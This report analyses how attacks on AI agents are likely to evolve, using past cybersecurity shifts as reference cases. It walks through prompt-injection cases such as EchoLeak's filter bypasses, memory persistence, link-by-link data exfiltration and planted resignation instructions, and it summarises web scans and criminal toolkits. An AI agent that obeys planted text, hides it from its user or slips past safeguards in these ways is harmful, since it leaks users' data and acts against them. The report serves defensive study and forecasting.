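# Forecasting how attacks on AI agents will change, using past shifts in cybersecurity

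## AI agents, attacks on them, and forecasting from past cases

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. These tools let the model act as well as produce text, so it can send an email it has drafted or delete a file it has read. People have connected agents to their mail, code, payment accounts and other agents, and an attacker who can steer an agent can reach everything it is connected to. We don't yet have decades of data on attacks on agents, but we do for attacks that followed earlier changes in technology, such as when websites began to query databases, office documents became able to run small programs, and telephones became computers. Forecasters can study what made attackers switch methods after each change and how long the switch took, then use the findings to forecast what attackers will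 do with agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that "agent" has no agreed definition and defines it as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This is close to the definition above.

### One task, step by step

Suppose Maria tells her mail agent to read the new messages, find out when the Lisbon office closes on Friday, and answer whoever asked. Her request goes into the model's context, the running text that the model reads before producing each piece of output. The model writes a command to open the mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the messages to the context. The model then writes a search query, and the software runs it and adds the text of a web page to the context. Finally, the model writes a reply and calls the tool that sends it.

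Outside text has entered twice, through Maria's mailbox and from the web. Anyone who knows her address can send her text, and she has no idea who wrote the text from the web. The reply is the more obvious action, but the search was also a minor one, because requesting a web page sends some text to whoever runs the site.

A growing share of the tools people download for AI agents can change things rather than only read or analyse them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that can make changes rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimates use from downloads, so the figures reflect what people downloaded more closely than what their agents did with the tools.

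### Prompt injection

An attacker may be able to turn Maria's agent against her just by sending her an email with a passage meant for the agent, without breaking into anything. This is called prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

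In the early examples, the attacker was the user. Indirect prompt injection instead hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Not what you've signed up for* described this attack in February 2023. In one experiment, the researchers planted an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and a second instruction that a particular search query would retrieve. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the user is now the victim, and that a single poisoned page can compromise everyone whose application retrieves it.

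The instructions can be mundane. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a planted email contained instructions for a browser agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a letter of resignation to the chief executive. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that criminals have begun hiding instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails.

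A language model may follow instructions in a stranger's email because it receives them in the same sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as Maria's request, and predicts the next token from that sequence. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart because the machine handles the two differently.

Developers label each stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent these labels internally. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label was in force. Because the wording stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran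 it on a short conversation about gardening. It identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the original labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The model was recognising reasoning by its style rather than its label. That conversation is a small case study on a small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others, and the classifier's measure of confusion predicts real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

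Training and filters have made the attack much less likely to work. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside firm ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with an automated check on their actions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The same scenarios succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model with a comparable check. However, the firm had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who keeps adjusting to the current one is harder to stop. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of a few in a thousand, and even at one in a thousand, an attack sent to a million agents would hijack about a thousand of them. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and David C thinks much the same.

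Developers who cannot rule out hijacking can still limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent takes in untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. Maria's agent meets all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule, under which an agent working without supervision should have no more than two such properties in a session. A mail agent could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real inbox, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first restriction keeps the planted text from reaching the agent, while the other two stop the theft even when the injection succeeds.

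Willison regards the route for sending stolen data out as the easiest of the three to close, but finding every such route can be surprisingly hard. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool so that an attacker could not simply make it open an address containing stolen data. In July 2026, as Willison recounts, Ayush Paul got round the restriction with a website that had links for the letters of the alphabet. The model spelled out its user's name by opening one link after another, and the site's owner could read the name from those visits. Anthropic has since closed the hole.

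Attacks can also cause harm without stealing data. The resignation letter attack leaked no secrets. It required planted text and an agent able to send mail in the user's name. Meta's rule accordingly widens the last condition to cover any change the agent can make.

### Autonomy and connectivity

Discussions of agents often conflate autonomy and connectivity. Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving each step. Connectivity is how many data sources, tools, accounts and other agents it can read from or act on.

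An agent's autonomy and connectivity can increase independently. For example, Maria's agent might start with access to one mailbox and web search, and a button she must press before it sends any reply. If she gets tired of the button and switches it off, the agent becomes more autonomous but has the same connections as before. If she instead keeps the button and links the agent to her calendar, her team's shared drive and her bank, only its connectivity increases. Stein similarly distinguishes an agent's configuration, which determines how autonomous it is, from its tools, which determine what it can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, also records autonomy and control separately from interaction with the surrounding ecosystem.

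They help an attacker in different ways, and a little arithmetic makes this clearer. Let *n* be the number of hostile texts that reach an agent in a month, *p* the share of them that the model follows, and *h* the average harm when it does. The expected harm is then

*n* × *p* × *h*.

Connectivity mostly raises *n*, the number of ways in. Once the calendar and the shared drive are connected, an attacker can use an invitation or a document instead of an email. Autonomy mostly raises *h*, the harm per success, because nobody has to approve what the hijacked agent sends, and it may take many further steps before anyone looks. Because the terms multiply, doubling both *n* and *h* quadruples the expected harm. The split is approximate, since connecting Maria's bank account gives few strangers a new way to write to her agent but makes a hijacking much more harmful. Where agents read each other's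 messages, one success can also produce the next attempt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail assistant that forwards the malicious text to all its user's contacts, whose own assistants then read it.

Removing human approvals adds only as much harm as those approvals were preventing, which may have been very little. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, 13.6% of them caught it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People may well be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment, but the gap is wide. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, which gave agents more autonomy for a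 great many users at once without connecting any new tools. Users had already been moving that way. In earlier Anthropic data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%.

"AI attack" can mean two things. An attack on an AI system makes somebody's agent work against them. An attack made with AI uses a model as the attacker's tool, as in 2025, when attackers exploited code-running tools for espionage. A forecast about attacks on agents concerns the first kind, but the second is relevant because a model can reduce the work of finding attacks that succeed. OpenAI trained a model to search for injections that work on its own browser agent, and the model found strategies that the company's human testers had not. An attacker with a similar model could try far more variants than a person would write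 by hand.

### Base rates, causes and lags

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a textbook. In McKinsey Quarterly, he recounts asking a colleague, Seymour, how similar teams had fared. Seymour had just estimated a finishing date close to everyone else's, but he now recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought their own team was slightly worse than those. *The outside view*, by Collins, reports that the book took eight years and that nobody ever used it.

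The other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. The 40% is a base rate, meaning how often (or, in other examples, how fast) something happened in that set. Seymour's survey was informal, as Kahneman admits, but it was still a better guide than the team's own plans.

It is difficult to choose which class of past cases to forecast from. Prompt injection resembles earlier attacks in which a machine mistook data for commands, but it also resembles the confidence tricks that people have long carried out by mail. These have different histories and would give different forecasts. David C warns in particular against relying on SQL injection, whose fix may have no equivalent for prompt injection. A base rate from past cases applies only if its cause is still present, so it helps to know why attacks changed in each case.

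Three things could cause a shift in attacks. A new interface may give outsiders a new way to feed input to machines before anyone has learned to defend it. Defenders may block a profitable method, causing attackers to move to another method or target, which is called displacement. Or the economics may change, so that a technique known for years becomes worth using because it is cheaper or because there is a new way to collect the money. Timing helps to distinguish these causes. If a new interface is the cause, attacks should grow as the interface spreads. If displacement is the cause, the old method should decline as the new one rises, soon after a defence arrives. An economic cause is most likely when the technique is old and only the price or the payment method is new. Sometimes all three happen within a year or two of each other, and then timing can't distinguish them.

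Two intervals measure how quickly attackers adopt a technique and defenders respond. The adoption lag runs from a technique's first public demonstration to its first documented mass malicious use. The response lag runs from that mass use to a fix that is switched on by default. Optional fixes don't count because they protect only the people who turn them on, as with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits what can leave the system. For indirect prompt injection, the adoption lag began no later than February 2023. The response lag could be negative if strong defences become standard before mass attacks begin. Both intervals depend on documentation, so if criminals use a method unnoticed for a year, the adoption lag will look longer than it was and the response lag shorter.

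This report compares AI agents with six past cases that each have something in common with them. SQL injection mixed commands with data. Network worms relied on connected, uniform machines, Office macros ran until a default changed, and malicious software packages arrived through components that users trusted. Ransomware grew with a new way for attackers to be paid. A list of only famous disasters would be a poor reference class, because attackers adopted every technique on it and so every technique has an adoption lag. The sixth case is therefore mobile phones, where forecasters expected mass malware and far less appeared. One such case in six is probably still too few, since techniques that never caught on leave few records, and a base rate from this set will tend to overstate the threat.

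## Attacks on AI agents from 2022 to 2026

The company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, four months before Willison coined the term. Researchers have since hijacked many of the best-known assistants and agents. We know much less about what criminals have done. The attacks researchers publish have become elaborate, while the ones other people have planted are mostly crude, and a large share of those aren't criminal.

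### Demonstrations by researchers

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded how far each attack got. They adapted the "kill chain", a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to divide a network break-in into steps. Their version has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text gets into the model's context.
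2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something that its training or its developer forbids, which is also known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text outlasts the session, either in a mailbox or document that the agent will read again or in the agent's own long-term memory.
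5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, agents or people.
7. Actions on objective: the agent does the harm the attacker wanted, such as sending out data or running a program.

Attackers can skip stages, and no attack in the set includes more than five. The table shows the results by period, with averages based on the researchers' coding of each case.

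| Period | Cases | Average number of stages | Four or more stages | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 4.0 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

The 2023 attacks went almost directly from entry to harm. For example, a user's chatbot read a poisoned page and leaked data from the conversation. Persistence and spread first appeared in March 2024 with Morris II, a demonstration attack that spread from one email assistant to the next. That September, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that it kept leaking data in later conversations. In October he achieved command and control through prompts alone, by making ChatGPT repeatedly check a web page for new instructions. Only one other attack in the set, against Microsoft Copilot in January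 2026, did the same. Others achieved command and control by making the agent install ordinary malware.

In 2025 researchers turned to attacking coding assistants. Seven of the 21 most recent cases involve them, compared with none of the first 15. These assistants can run programs on a developer's machine and often have access to passwords and keys. The security firm Trail of Bits showed that text planted in a bug report could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a project, in a form that could pass human review.

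EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a typical four-stage case. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and their company's files. Researchers at Aim Security worked out the attack in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it step by step in *EchoLeak*. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Its instructions to Copilot were worded like ordinary requests to a colleague, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put confidential details from the documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

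The attack got past two more Microsoft safeguards without the employee clicking on anything. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The other blocked images from unapproved sites, but the attack sent its request through an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and reported no known use against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. The flaw is among the most serious in the set, and its lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because victims would have had trouble noticing the attack. The email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the employee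 would have seen only a broken image. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail, would have been even harder to notice. The stolen data left from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and company network might have recorded nothing.

### How much the trend shows

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more stages. They report 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract and 15 in their introduction, but their case-by-case coding adds up to 22. The introduction probably covers only 2025–26, for which 15 is the correct figure.

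A bigger problem is that the 2023 figure is based on three attacks, and most of the rise comes from comparing those three with later ones. The average hardly changed between 2024 and 2025–26. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% of 12 cases to 71% of 21, but that difference could easily be chance. Morris II had already reached the maximum of five stages in March 2024.

Researchers built nearly all of these attacks, so the set mainly records what researchers chose to try. Rehberger alone accounts for 12 of the 36 cases, and Nassi, who co-wrote the study, helped create three of the nine attacks with five stages. Eight of the 21 most recent cases date from August 2025, the month of the big hacking conferences in Las Vegas. A poisoned page that leaked a conversation was new enough to publish in 2023, but by 2025 a researcher needed something more elaborate, so simple attacks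 would have dropped out of a list of prominent ones even if they were still the most common. The set does include one real loss of money, in November 2024, when someone talked an AI agent called Freysa out of $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but Freysa was a public game whose creators had invited people to try.

The coding is also generous in places. For EchoLeak, the researchers count the email's wait in the mailbox as persistence and Copilot's automatic mixing of outside mail with internal files as privilege escalation. Both are features of the product that required nothing extra from the attacker. In nine of the 17 cases with persistence, the attacker's text just sat in a mailbox, shared document or similar store until the agent retrieved it. If persistence were not counted in those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

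The set is therefore better evidence about products than about attackers. An attacker can reach an agent by email only if the agent reads the mailbox, and can run a program through a coding assistant only if the assistant can run programs. As developers added these connections, longer attacks became possible, and researchers built them quickly. Within days of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed how to steal files through it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The following month, *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, 2026) described another data leak in a coding assistant, which began when a user opened a folder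 containing planted text and sent the assistant a message.

### Injections on the public web

Two teams have searched web pages for planted instructions to find out what people other than researchers are doing. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of pages every month.

Google's threat intelligence teams first searched pages for typical phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. Most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the teams then used Google's Gemini model to classify each phrase as either part of the page's subject or out of place. People checked the remaining results.

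Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes that would make an assistant change its tone, and others had added guidance on how to summarise the page. Businesses had planted instructions to recommend them over competitors. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data or make an agent delete the user's files, but the team thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners and unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025.

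The number of pages in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year. Google gives no absolute counts, so the increase could be a dozen pages or several thousand. A comparison over three months is also a weak basis for a trend.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) do give counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They checked the 31,206 matches, partly by hand and partly in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 12,075 came from the archive, where they appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million searched.

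The researchers sorted the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of those cover 95% of all cases. The most common one tells the model to return random numbers. Shared templates alone don't show that criminals are involved, because people copying a joke or a server setting from each other would produce the same pattern. One of the most widely shared templates, found on 1,018 hosts, only asks the model to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint, in a smaller study, also found shared templates across many sites and took them as a sign of organised tooling. That may be true of the sites Forcepoint examined.

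Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract data, on ten hosts. Nine were aimed at getting a model to reveal its developer's instructions, and four at getting other secrets.

To test whether these injections would have worked, the team took 100 of them and had 13 models summarise the pages they came from, with each page in four formats. Small models given plain text followed the planted instruction 8% of the time, the highest rate for any group. The closed commercial models followed it in five of 800 attempts, or 0.6%, and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their attempts. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

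Plain text was the riskiest format because it leaves out the page's code, which can show that a sentence is hidden from human visitors. Models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text, against 1.1% when they received the code. Some of that difference arose because the code was often too long for the smaller models, which then failed to answer at all.

These figures don't measure how often a real agent would follow an injected instruction. The models had no tools and could only write a summary, whereas an agent may have extra safeguards as well as more ways to cause harm. The injections were also mostly crude, so their low success rate is weak evidence of how well a carefully built attack like EchoLeak would work. About half of the injections were in the headers that a server sends with a page, which many agents never see.

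Both scans probably undercount. They look for known phrases, and a site can show one version of a page to an archive's crawler and another to an AI agent. More importantly, they cover only the public web. Maria's mail agent is most exposed through her inbox, and nobody can search everyone's inboxes. Email security companies see only their own customers' mail.

### Site owners and defenders

Most of the injections on the web come from people allowed to edit the page. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78.4% to the site's own operator. Another 20.1% were in content that a third party had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in user comments.

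Many operators are trying to keep AI systems away from their material. The researchers counted 4,093 injections that tell models not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. Another 3,096 are meant to detect bots. A typical one asks any AI filling in a form to include a particular word, which gives the bot away. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it write nonsense. Some injections count in more than one group. The researchers classify disruption as offensive, but its main targets include crawlers that collect pages in bulk, and a site owner who feeds nonsense to a crawler may see this as self-defence. Google found one site that sent AI visitors to a page of text that never finished loading.

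Two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, so these injections look like a lasting feature of the web. Counting them all as attacks would greatly overstate the criminal threat.

Some defenders go further and plant decoys. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instructions, on 18 hosts, that tell an AI agent to contact a particular address or do something else that reveals the agent. A decoy could also catch agents that criminals use for break-ins, because an attacker's agent reads untrusted text just as Maria's does. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign in which criminals used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to break into systems and steal card data. Although this was an attack using AI rather than an attack on an AI agent, it gives companies a reason to plant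 instructions of their own.

Commercial uses are harder to classify. Of the 1,521 injections meant to improve somebody's reputation, 502 were written to get positive reviews and 48 to promote a job candidate. One spa in Costa Rica hid instructions for AI models to praise it and leave out any criticism. Such text resembles the older practice of stuffing pages with keywords to fool search engines, and it can mislead a user without breaking into any system.

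A case from December 2026 shows how closely a defensive injection can resemble an attack. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a developer who was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some requests stopped returning normal answers and instead returned a long, unrelated English text asking the agent for the user's login name, email address and public IP address, as well as the agent's task and instructions.

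Alibaba Cloud said that the agent's frequent requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because the developer also received the text after a single request that carried the tool's identifier. One other user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and there is no sign that any agent handed over the data. But the developer's tests suggested that the text came from Alibaba's own servers, and the connection had a valid security certificate, so an agent that trusted anything from an authenticated supplier would have had no reason to refuse.

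### Criminal use

The clearest early criminal case is a scam page that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments, and it contained hidden instructions telling any AI system that reviewed the advertisement to approve it. The scammers made 24 attempts on the same page, using methods such as invisible text, encoded text and several languages, and labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, reports no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working review system.

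The scammers clearly wanted to get past automated screening so that they could keep deceiving people in the usual way. In most demonstrations, by contrast, the attacker tries to take over a victim's agent.

Unit 42 concludes from this and other examples that criminals are using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Google's researchers looked at broadly similar pages and saw mostly experiments and pranks. The two differ partly because Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden instruction on a website to delete an agent's database therefore counts as critical, however unlikely the agent is to obey. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, compared with 14.2% for destroying data and 9.5% for getting past content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't publish the number of cases behind these percentages, and its parent company sells protection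 against the attacks. The advertisement is good evidence that scammers have tried the technique, but "weaponised" seems too strong for attacks that nobody has seen succeed.

By summer 2026, less skilled criminals could buy tools for attacking AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July, reports that sellers on closed criminal forums were offering tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so if Maria's agent summarised her week, it could read the planted text without her ever opening the invitation. Other sellers were planning to put hidden instructions in online advertisements, which would let attackers reach an agent through a site they didn't control.

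A tool can be on sale without anyone having used it successfully. Proofpoint's researchers doubted that an agent would even process the instructions in one of the sample PDFs. They also noted that the great majority of public reports still came from research rather than observed attacks, and that criminals had changed their daily work less than many security managers had expected. Toolkits still matter for a forecast because they lower the skill a buyer needs, and their sale suggests that at least some sellers expect customers.

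Reports of malicious use have become more frequent since then. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushed agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In September, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) described a hacking group that had put a prompt inside its malware to interfere with AI tools that analyse suspicious code. The prompt mentioned nuclear weapons, presumably to make the model refuse to continue the analysis. In October, Mascellino reported that the security company Barracuda had discovered phishing emails designed to work on both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

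In both the malware and fake advertisement cases, the attackers targeted the defenders' AI. Such an injection succeeds if the model gives a wrong verdict or none. Attackers can also add it to an existing scam or piece of malware with almost no effort, and if it fails, the original attack still works. That may explain why they have adopted it sooner than attacks like EchoLeak, which required several bypasses in one product.

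Whether all this amounts to mass malicious use depends on the standard. If the term requires that criminals have hijacked many people's agents and caused harm, public reporting had not established a case by early December 2026. The adoption lag for indirect prompt injection, counted from February 2023, would then be three years and ten months so far. If attempts are enough, the phishing emails of October 2026 might qualify, depending on how many the criminals sent, and the lag would be about three years and eight months. The stricter standard is safer for comparing agents with past cases, because people have been planting crude injections for years with little visible effect.

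## Why attackers are slow to change methods

Researchers showed in February 2023 that planted text could hijack an AI assistant, yet most criminals still use older methods. Such delays are common. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) start from the finding that attackers on the web concentrate on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) in public databases. Allodi and colleagues assume that attackers avoid work and won't pay for a new exploit, the code that uses a vulnerability, while the old one still earns enough. Security standards, by contrast, often assume that someone will eventually exploit every serious flaw.

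Their model covers mass attackers, who earn a little from each of many targets. These attackers mostly get their exploits from a shared pool, for example by renting them on underground markets. The researchers therefore treat all attackers with the same aim, such as infecting Windows computers in the United States, as a single decision-maker.

### The work-averse attacker

An exploit loses value as people repair their machines. After time *t*, the number of machines on which it still works is

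*N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*).

*N* is the number of machines the attacker could target, *θ* is the share of them that were vulnerable at the start, and *λ* is the rate at which owners patch the vulnerability or otherwise block the attack. The constant e is about 2.718, and the expression means that the pool of vulnerable machines shrinks by the same proportion every day. Poireault reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) that Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws already in use by attackers. If the pool halves every 87 days, about 5% of it is left after a year. A pool of a million machines would shrink to roughly 55,000, which may still be plenty for an attacker.

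Running an old exploit costs little. The attacker has to keep disguising it from antivirus software, but tools can do that in minutes. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, *C*, which the attacker pays before earning anything from it. Let *r* be the daily income from one infected machine, and let *δ* be the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth for each day the attacker has to wait for it. If the new exploit raises the vulnerable share from *θ* to *θ′*, its total discounted income is

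*r* × *N* × (*θ′* − *θ*) / (*λ* + *δ*).

A new exploit is worth building only if the total gain it adds across all machines exceeds its cost, *C*. Machines that the old exploit already reaches add nothing to that total. An attacker who can break into one version of a program therefore has little reason to pay for another flaw in the same version, however serious it is.

Allodi and colleagues also derive how long an attacker waits when the new exploit is still too expensive:

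*T* = (1/*δ*) × log[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) × (*θ′* − *θ*) × *N*].

The wait, *T*, gets longer as the cost rises, and shorter as the income per machine or the number of newly reachable machines rises. These directions are plausible, but the formula is less well founded. In the model, the old exploit earns the same whether or not the attacker adds a new one, so an attacker who maximised profit would add it immediately or never. The finite wait comes from an extra condition the researchers place on marginal profit. Waiting makes more sense if the new exploit also works on machines whose owners have fixed the old flaw, because the number of those machines grows every day.

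### Evidence from antivirus records

The researchers tested the model on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. Because they couldn't see when attackers built their exploits, they measured the time between two attacks on similar machines and checked whether both used the same vulnerability. This gave them 2,324,500 pairs of attacks. There were only 1,573 distinct attack signatures, although the study's subtitle mentions two million. In one entry, 52 American computers received an attack on a flaw catalogued in 2003 and, 70 days later, an attack on one catalogued in 2009.

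| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Attackers use one exploit per software version | Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind for every type of software, but results for servers were mixed and Internet Explorer was an exception |
| They prefer flaws that are easy to exploit | Supported indirectly: easy new flaws went with fewer attacked machines, as expected if a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself |
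| A new exploit takes more than 100 days to overtake an old one | It took about 800 days |
| Attackers wait longer if many machines are still open to the old exploit, and less long if a new one would reach many more | Consistent with the data, but the measured effect of time was very small |
| A more damaging exploit needs fewer victims | Supported in three of the four versions of the analysis |

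For about 800 days after a first attack, a repeat was more likely than an attack on a different vulnerability. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015) had earlier found that an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it. The results agree, but both come from Symantec's records, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

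The exception for Internet Explorer came from a single pair of flaws in version 7. Attackers used both, although the model predicts that they would use only one. The researchers found from the published code that the second exploit was essentially the first with its parts rearranged and its variables renamed, so it had taken almost no effort to make. This is one case, but it suggests that attackers use additional exploits when these take little work to make.

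The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and when it left out information about the users, the estimated effect of time was the opposite of what was expected. The data also cover only attempted attacks, so they don't show whether attackers decided to keep using old methods. Infected machines that keep spreading an old attack automatically would produce the same long tail, even if no attacker had chosen to keep using it.

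Allodi and colleagues also consider other explanations for why attackers are slow to change. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write reliable exploits, or attackers have trouble finding suppliers for the parts they need. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because an AI model that writes exploits would remove a shortage of skill but might do little for a criminal who can't find a trustworthy supplier.

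### Attacks that must scale

Even a cheap attack can lose money if it reaches too few profitable victims. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that an attack can be a business only if its average gain exceeds its average cost, counting failed attempts. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

Some attacks are scalable, meaning their cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Sending twice as much spam, for example, costs little more. Most types of attack don't scale because they need some work for each victim. Those that do scale are easy to notice, which attracts both defenders and rival criminals.

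An attacker who works on one victim at a time has to know who is worth the effort. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. Few signs are that good. For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is about 14 times as common in women who have cancer as in women who don't.

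Breaking in is also only part of the work for attackers who want money. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Stolen bank passwords are cheap because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on before that happens. New payment methods can make it easier to collect money, as they did for ransomware.

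A web page with planted instructions is a scalable attack, because it takes the same effort whether a hundred agents read it or a million. The attacker doesn't know which agents can reach anything valuable, but a hijacked agent could find out by searching its user's mailbox. Agents may therefore weaken Herley's point about finding victims more than his point about getting paid.

### An illustrative calculation

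The figures in this example are invented, apart from the $30,000 toolkit price and the 87-day patching time. Suppose a criminal group lives off ordinary phishing and could earn an extra $1,000 a month by also attacking agents. If the attack cost $30,000 to build, the group would need 30 months to recover the money, even if the income never fell. If the income halved every 87 days, it would fall by about a fifth each month and total only about $4,100. To recover the $30,000, the group would need an attack whose income took almost 21 months to halve.

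If a toolkit earns the group an extra $1,000 in the first month, renting it for $150 a month, the lowest price Proofpoint reported, leaves the group $850 ahead that month. The group can also cancel when the toolkit stops working. The seller can spread the fixed cost among customers, and 20 of them paying $150 a month would cover $30,000 in ten months. A market in toolkits can therefore make a switch affordable when no single buyer would have paid for it. All this depends on the toolkit earning the extra $1,000, which nobody has shown.

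Agents are also repaired differently from the computers in Symantec's records. Allodi and Massacci found that the rate of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on when people learned of a flaw. Companies that host agents can update them all at once. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, no users were left vulnerable to it, and no customer had to install a patch. An expensive attack on one flaw in one product could become worthless overnight. Planted text that relies on models' general tendency to follow instructions costs less and may keep working longer, even if it rarely succeeds.

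### What AI does to the cost

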